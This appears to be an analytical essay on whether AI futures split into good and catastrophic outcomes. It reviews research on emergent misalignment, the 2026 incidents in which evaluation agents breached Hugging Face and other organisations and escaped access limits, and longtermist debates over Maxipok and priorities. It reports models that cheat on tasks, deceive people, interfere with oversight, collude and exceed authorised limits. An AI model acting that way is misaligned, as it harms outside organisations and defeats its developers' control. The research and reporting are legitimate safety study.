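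*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the experimenters picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so the flaws in the code can't have been the whole cause. The effect seems to have depended on examples in which somebody asked for help and received something harmful without being told.

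*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern outside programming. Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Models trained on good advice about the same subjects stayed aligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously absurd advice.

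The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a model only by rewarding bad answers, without giving it examples to copy. A reward is a single number that carries little information about how to be bad in general, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already contained some representation of general badness, which the training strengthened. They looked for it with a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, many of which people can interpret. The most influential feature responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

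Wang and colleagues' explanation for the spread is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from the text it first trains on. Bad advice is more likely to come from a villain, so training on it strengthens the villain character, including its other habits. Later work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues changed single features in open-weight models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) presents evidence that different narrow tasks draw on the same internal structure, which exists before the fine-tuning.

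This is some evidence for an all-or-nothing view. If good behaviour consisted of separate habits, training a model on bad code would make it a bad programmer and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. But if the habits belong to one character, a small fault in training could damage behaviour well beyond the task being trained, and developers may find it hard to produce a system whose goals are three-quarters right.

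The partial rates are some evidence against it, but they have more than one possible explanation. A rate of 20% could come from a model that is slightly malicious in every answer and sometimes malicious enough to be counted, or from one that plays a villain in one answer out of five and a helpful assistant in the rest. The villain explanation fits the second case better, where each answer is close to all or nothing even though the model's overall behaviour is mixed.

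Misaligned models also differ in how they misbehave. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, yet they deceived people more and interfered more with oversight. These models were partly misaligned, but a developer who relied on the main test would have thought them safe.

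Many models hardly show emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, with 240 prompts for each. They confirmed the result for GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open-weight models became misaligned in both training runs. This makes emergent misalignment seem more like a quirk of particular models than a general property of AI systems. However, those two models were among the largest, with over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models tended to show a stronger effect. If that trend continues, failures in future systems could spread more widely than failures in today's.

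### How easily developers can undo it

An all-or-nothing view of the future also requires failures to persist. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misaligned answers almost disappeared. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate of such answers to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misbehaviour decreased but did not quite return to their original level.

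Developers may also be able to stop training before a model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that a model usually learned its task first. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still as well aligned as a version trained on secure code. Stopping early avoided misalignment in all seven affected runs, though in two of them the model had learned only 75% and 87% of the task.

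Other attempts to prevent or undo misalignment have been less successful. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that, during training, penalises the features responsible for misalignment. It worked for one pass through the data, but with longer training the misalignment returned by another internal route. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a stricter method that removes the relevant directions instead of penalising them, and it still worked after a second pass.

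Some of the quick recoveries may also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this apparent recovery was largely due to the length of the responses in the training data. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, further training could still make the models misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. Nobody has shown whether response length also affected the result with 120 examples.

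*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites several ways to realign a model quickly, but also warns that bad actors can easily misalign one. If both alignment and misalignment are this easy to reverse, neither is permanent in today's models. This counts against the idea that an AI system falls into one of two states and stays there. It also suggests that a well-aligned system may not stay that way without further effort.

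A low rate of misbehaviour is less reassuring when a single failure can do more harm. If a system acts badly in 6% of its decisions, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one bad decision in ten is 46%. Even at 0.5%, the chance of at least one in a hundred is 39%. If people can repair the damage, the outcome is mostly good with some harm, but if one bad decision is enough to end human control, a system that behaves well nearly all the time can still produce the worst outcome. These rates are not estimates of that risk, because the experiments measured answers to questions rather than decisions that could end human control.

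The misaligned models were also easy to detect. They gave openly malicious answers to simple questions, and there is no evidence that they tried to avoid retraining. The race ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, depends on a system that hides its aims until nobody can correct it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. According to The Next Web's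 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April. It later halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

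Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access, and the company stopped the run. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

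A gradual path would contain many events like these, in which AI systems harmed outsiders, people found out, and the companies changed their plans. The failure in the Hugging Face attack was partial, since about 500 of the agents did not take part. But 700 agents did go wrong together, which shows that using many agents doesn't average out a fault they share.

The pauses are some evidence against the fear that competition will force every company to keep going. But OpenAI's pause lasted only two weeks, while a model typically spends seven weeks at the top of the ECI. It shows that a company will accept a short delay after a public embarrassment. Shelving a finished model is a bigger sacrifice, but a company would find it much harder to do if it believed, like the two companies in *AI 2027*, that a two-month lead would decide the outcome.

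The repeated incidents can support either a bimodal or a continuous view of outcomes. Each response limited the damage, but none prevented the next failure, and in the first incident the victim noticed before the developer did. If AI systems become more capable faster than companies learn to control them, a series of small failures could end in one that nobody can repair.

People who expect two peaks would also have predicted incidents like these. They think the decisive failure will come from systems more powerful than today's, and that weaker systems are bound to fail in recoverable ways first. Suppose they would have given an 80% chance to a year with several correctable incidents, and people who expect a broad middle would have said 90%. Someone who began undecided should then raise their confidence in the broad middle only from 50% to 53%. In all of these cases the developers could still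 switch off their agents, retrain them or decline to release them. The two groups' predictions differ sharply only for systems that could stop developers from doing so.

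## What the difference means for choosing interventions

Governments, donors and researchers must choose what to work on before anyone knows which distribution is right. Some projects mainly lower the chance of catastrophe, and others mainly improve the futures in which humanity survives. The shape of the distribution affects the choice between them, but less directly than people often assume.

### Two ways to add value

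In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi compare each action with a baseline in which the decision-maker simply wastes the time or money. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The letters *x* and *b* mark the action and the baseline. If a catastrophe has a value of 0, the action adds

*Px* × *Kx* − *Pb* × *Kb*.

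Subtracting *Px* × *Kb* and adding it back changes nothing, but it lets us sort the terms into two parts:

gain = (*Px* − *Pb*) × *Kb* + *Px* × (*Kx* − *Kb*).

The part with (*Px* − *Pb*) is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by changing the chance of catastrophe. The part with (*Kx* − *Kb*) is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by changing how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe.

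Suppose *P* is 0.8 and *K* is 0.1, which is close to what MacAskill believes. Raising *P* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to *P* × *K*, and raising *K* by one point adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Now suppose that *K* is 0.9, because most surviving civilisations end up near the best, and that nothing anyone does could raise it above 0.905. Raising *P* by one point then adds 0.009, while improving *K* adds at most 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004.

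Raising *P* by one point does not take the same effort as raising *K* by one point. In the first case, a donor should still fund work on survival if the same money would raise *P* by more than eight times as many points as it would raise *K*. Nobody has measured that ratio, so the formula alone can't determine the choice.

MacAskill also compares complete solutions. With *P* at 0.8 and *K* at 0.1, ending all risk of catastrophe would add 0.02, while making every surviving future the best feasible one would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising *K* from 0.1 to just 0.125 would add as much as ending all the risk. If *K* is 0.9 instead, ending the risk would add 0.18 and making surviving futures the best feasible would add 0.08. These are the largest possible gains, and no available project would achieve them in full.

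MacAskill adds a point from Philip Trammell that slightly weakens the case for survival work. A world that only just escapes catastrophe is probably less well coordinated than one that was never in danger, so its future may be worth less than average. If a project raises *P* from 0.80 to 0.81 and the rescued futures are worth 0.05 each, it adds 0.0005, not 0.001. In the formula, existential impact is still 0.001, but the rescued futures lower the average, so trajectory impact is −0.0005.

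### Same average, different shape

For a risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about expected value, the shape of the distribution matters only if it affects what actions can change. With *P* = 0.8 and *K* = 0.1 as before, raising *P* by one percentage point adds 0.001 to expected value, whether every surviving future is worth 0.1 or a tenth of them are worth 1 and the rest almost nothing.

The way to raise *K* depends on the distribution. If every surviving future is worth 0.1, people have to make the typical future better, whereas if a tenth are excellent and the rest nearly worthless, they have to make excellent futures more common. Raising the value of every surviving future from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.008, and so does raising the share of excellent futures from 10% to 11%. But these two changes may require quite different projects, and one may be much harder than the other.

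*P* and *K* also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. If every near-worthless future counts as one, then in the all-or-nothing version *P* is 0.08 and *K* is 1. Raising the share of excellent futures from 10% to 11% then raises *P* from 0.08 to 0.088. The gain is still 0.008, but it now counts entirely as existential impact instead of trajectory impact. Two people can therefore agree on every forecast and support the same project but disagree about whether it reduces existential risk.

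### A world government that ends a 1% risk

MacAskill and Assadi test Maxipok with a case they call Strong World Government. In this hypothetical, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and there is a 1% chance that they do so this century. A strong world government would eliminate this risk. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and tighten control over citizens, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all times.

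If survival without the government has a value of 1, refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and accepting it gives 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Accepting has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. Maxipok implies accepting the government because it includes only the existential impact, although refusing is better by 0.04. Accepting would be right only if the risk were above 5%.

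The example depends on the loss being permanent. If the government lasted one century in a future of a million centuries and had no lasting effects, the loss would be 5% of a millionth of the total, and accepting it would be an easy choice. So the example counts against Maxipok only if lock-in is possible at levels of value well above catastrophe.

The example counts against Maxipok even if futures worth 0.95 and 1 belong to the same cluster, which would make the example consistent with Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi say that Dichotomy supports Maxipok only if people can meaningfully change the chance of catastrophe and if differences within a cluster are very small compared with the distance between clusters. Their example suggests that those differences must also be small compared with the change in probability that people can achieve. A cluster between 0.9 and 1 looks narrow, but moving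 from the bottom to the top is worth as much as a ten-percentage-point change in the risk of extinction, and most projects change that risk by far less.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

To test Maxipok more generally, MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the definite claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best on existential impact. For example, an action that achieves at least 90% of the greatest possible gain might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

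Suppose the best available project adds 0.0100, all of it by preventing catastrophe, and no project has a larger existential impact. A second project adds 0.0095, of which only 0.0010 comes from preventing catastrophe. The second project achieves 95% of the greatest gain but only 10% of the greatest existential impact, and one such project in a high-stakes decision is enough to refute the claim.

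That makes the claim easy to refute, and a critic on the EA Forum objects that it is much stronger than the rule of thumb Bostrom offered. A rule of thumb should be judged by how often it leads to good choices, compared with other rules the same people might follow. Strong World Government shows that Maxipok sometimes fails, which Maxipok's supporters can accept. The critic also points out that proving better actions exist doesn't tell people how to find them. A donor who gives up Maxipok and then picks trajectory projects badly could do less good than before.

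It would be hard to test which rule leads to better results, since nobody can observe the outcomes over millions of years. But the decisions in which Maxipok fails may be easy to recognise in advance. For example, if a proposal would reduce a risk by imposing a permanent institution on everyone, its supporters can be asked to estimate both the reduction in risk and the institution's long-term effects.

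The weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most harmful lock-ins would destroy over 90% of the future's value, gives Maxipok a better defence. Suppose ten harmful lock-ins are equally likely, and that nine would destroy 95% of the value and one would destroy 50%. The nine then account for 94% of the expected loss, so someone who follows Maxipok will miss very little. If instead five would destroy 95% and five would destroy 50%, the more destructive five account for only 66%.

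Nobody knows which split is closer to the truth. The weaker claim is also about losses relative to a future without the lock-in. If that future would achieve only 10% of the possible value, as MacAskill expects, preventing every harmful lock-in would still leave the other 90% unrealized.

Another argument for Maxipok is that survival is an easier goal to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world. They are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on a procedure for deciding. Because rivals could follow it together, Maxipok may do more good than a more accurate rule that sets them against each other.

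MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. With *P* at 0.8 and *K* at 0.1, the expected value is 0.08, so the threshold is 0.00008. A decision meets this threshold if it changes *P* by 0.08 percentage points or *K* by 0.01 percentage points. The threshold is low enough that a great many decisions about AI might meet it. The proposal therefore widens the list of candidates but gives no guidance on choosing among them.

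### When high risk lowers the value of reducing it

In the formula, a high chance of catastrophe favours work on survival. If *P* is 0.1, raising *K* by 0.01 adds only 0.001, and raising *P* by the same amount adds more whenever *K* is above 0.1. But *K* is lower if risk stays high in later centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that pessimism about risk can therefore make reducing it less valuable.

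He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

*v* × (1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Survival secures this century's value and a chance at all the later ones, which together are worth *v*/*r*. The gain is

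*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Halving the risk is worth half a century whatever the starting level, so going from 20% to 10% is worth as much as going from 2% to 1%. Each percentage point of reduction is therefore worth less when the risk is higher, at 0.05 centuries when the risk starts at 20% and 0.5 centuries when it starts at 2%.

Thorstad finds that survival work can still be enormously valuable if humanity is in a short "time of perils", after which the risk becomes very low. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead of two, the same cut is worth only 0.1 centuries. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend heavily on staying alive if the danger lasts a weekend,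 but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

He doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon, because the technologies that make this century dangerous will probably keep getting more powerful. However, he sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage the risks. Many people who expect lock-in this century believe some version of this argument, so his doubts don't apply to their main reason for optimism.

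High risk in later centuries also makes trajectory work less valuable, since an improvement lasts only as long as civilisation does. The next table extends Thorstad's models to a project that makes every century 1% better. A value of 1 in the table equals the value of one century like this one.

| Risk of extinction per century | Cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Making every century 1% better |
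|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% forever | 0.1 | 10 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 16 | 6 |

Work on survival is most valuable when the risk is high but brief. If the risk is low and stays low, lasting improvements are worth far more.

### The debate of March 2025

The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, held a debate on this choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users debated whether the next person or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. They voted by placing their avatars on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could attach a comment (Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*).

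The votes are hard to interpret because people understood the question differently, so two people who both wanted to prevent an AI takeover could vote in opposite directions. "Our" extinction meant the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI systems. If AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, that might not count as extinction. In the *Discussion Thread*, one voter therefore treated most work against AI takeover as improving the future rather than preventing extinction, and voted against the statement. Another ignored the definition and voted for it.

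In the comments, which are more useful than the positions, many voters said that improving the future was probably more important than survival but that they saw no way to do it. One asked for an example of a project from twenty years ago that aimed to improve the distant future and still mattered. Others preferred survival because so many moral views support it, or because later generations could improve the future themselves if they existed. Voters who favored improving the future often worried about suffering, and some doubted that survival would be good.

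MacAskill defended trajectory work in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). He argued that society already has strong reasons to prevent extinction, whereas hardly anyone wants to pay for better use of distant galaxies. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country is worth over $1 trillion to Americans. He didn't expect them to spend that much, but he thought they would spend more as the dangers became clearer.

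Other participants replied that agencies use the $10 million figure to compare small safety measures, and that it is a poor guide to what a country would pay to avoid extinction. Their objection weakens the estimate, but not the point that far more people care about staying alive than about galaxies.

MacAskill's main reason for optimism about trajectory work was the history of AI safety. A decade earlier, he had doubted that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there were almost no organisations to join or fund. Research and new organisations changed that. The comparison is encouraging, but people tend to remember the fields that took off and forget the ones that didn't. Trajectory work also includes questions that can't be tested by experiment, such as how to divide the stars, whereas safety researchers can run experiments on today's AI models.

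Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that extinction is permanent but a change in values might fade. He asked whether the case for trajectory work depended on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was considerably more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely. Their disagreement matters more than the vote, because without lock-in most attempts to raise *K* would have no lasting effect.

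Some participants in *Existential Choices Debate Week* thought the question unhelpful. One argued that few projects clearly count as either preventing extinction or improving the future, and that arguing about extinction in public could drive away allies. Another thought that work serving both purposes could do more to improve the future than work aimed only at improving it.

### Which interventions change places

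The table below gives a rough judgement of how much six kinds of work matter on three views of what happens to civilisations that survive. It leaves out differences in cost.

| Kind of work | Nearly all end up near the best | A few end up near the best, the rest near zero | They end up all over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | High | High if it gives AI good goals | Middling to high |
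| Delaying AI | High if it helps alignment | High if people use the time to reflect | High if people use the time well |
| Preventing seizures of power | Low | Middling | High |
| Rules for digital minds | Low | Middling | High |
| Space governance | Low | Middling | High |
| Support for moral reflection | Low | High | High |

Alignment research is the obvious priority for anyone who thinks survival nearly guarantees a near-best future. Raising *P* by one percentage point is worth nine times as much to them as to someone who puts *K* at 0.1. Alignment research is still important on the other views, because most plans for a better future depend on AI systems doing what people intend.

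Whether outcomes are bimodal or continuous affects which kind of alignment seems worth having. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, so the future depends on whoever gives the orders. MacAskill also wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values. Such a system might refuse to help a dictator, but it would be harder to correct if its developers chose the wrong values.

Delaying AI, for instance through an international cap on computing power, could raise both *P* and *K*. Suppose a ten-year delay adds one percentage point of risk from other sources, such as pandemics that AI would have helped to prevent. Someone who puts *K* at 0.9 and sees no way to raise it should accept the delay only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than one percentage point. Someone who puts *K* at 0.1 would also accept it if ten years of debate raised *K* by more than about an eighth of a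 percentage point. A delay could do harm on either view if only the more careful developers stopped.

Preventing seizures of power rises further in priority than almost any other intervention. A coup would hardly matter in the long run if every ruler eventually did what was best. But if a permanent dictatorship would lower the value of the future by 0.08, and better safeguards would cut its chance from 5% to 2.5%, those safeguards would raise *K* by 0.002 and the expected value by 0.0016. Raising the chance of survival by 1.6 percentage points would add the same expected value. Possible safeguards include spreading control of advanced AI among several countries and companies.

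Rules for digital minds could affect a large share of all future lives, and mistakes could make some futures worse than extinction. But lawmakers could grant too few rights or too many, and they may have to act before anyone understands which systems can suffer. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major laws and treaties expire unless governments renew them. Expiry dates would be useful if the early rules are likely to be wrong, though a group that gained power under the first version could block any change.

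Space governance matters most if the first groups to claim distant resources can keep them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on acquiring or settling these resources. If the groups that would use their share well received 11% of all resources instead of 10%, *K* would rise by about 0.01. When *P* is 0.8 and *K* is 0.1, that is as valuable as raising the chance of survival by eight percentage points. One voter in the March debate worried that such work is close to zero-sum, since 5% more of the universe for utilitarians means 5% less for everyone else. If every group tried to enlarge its share, their efforts would largely cancel out and might start a conflict. A fair procedure for dividing space would be easier to defend, and more groups would have a reason to support it.

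Supporting moral reflection is a low priority only if survivors will find the best future anyway. If outcomes are all-or-nothing because values are fragile, it becomes a high priority, so people who expect two peaks need not work on survival alone. MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions carefully while keeping their options open. Reaching it would take work on both survival and reflection, and the most powerful people would have to be willing to act on what they learned.
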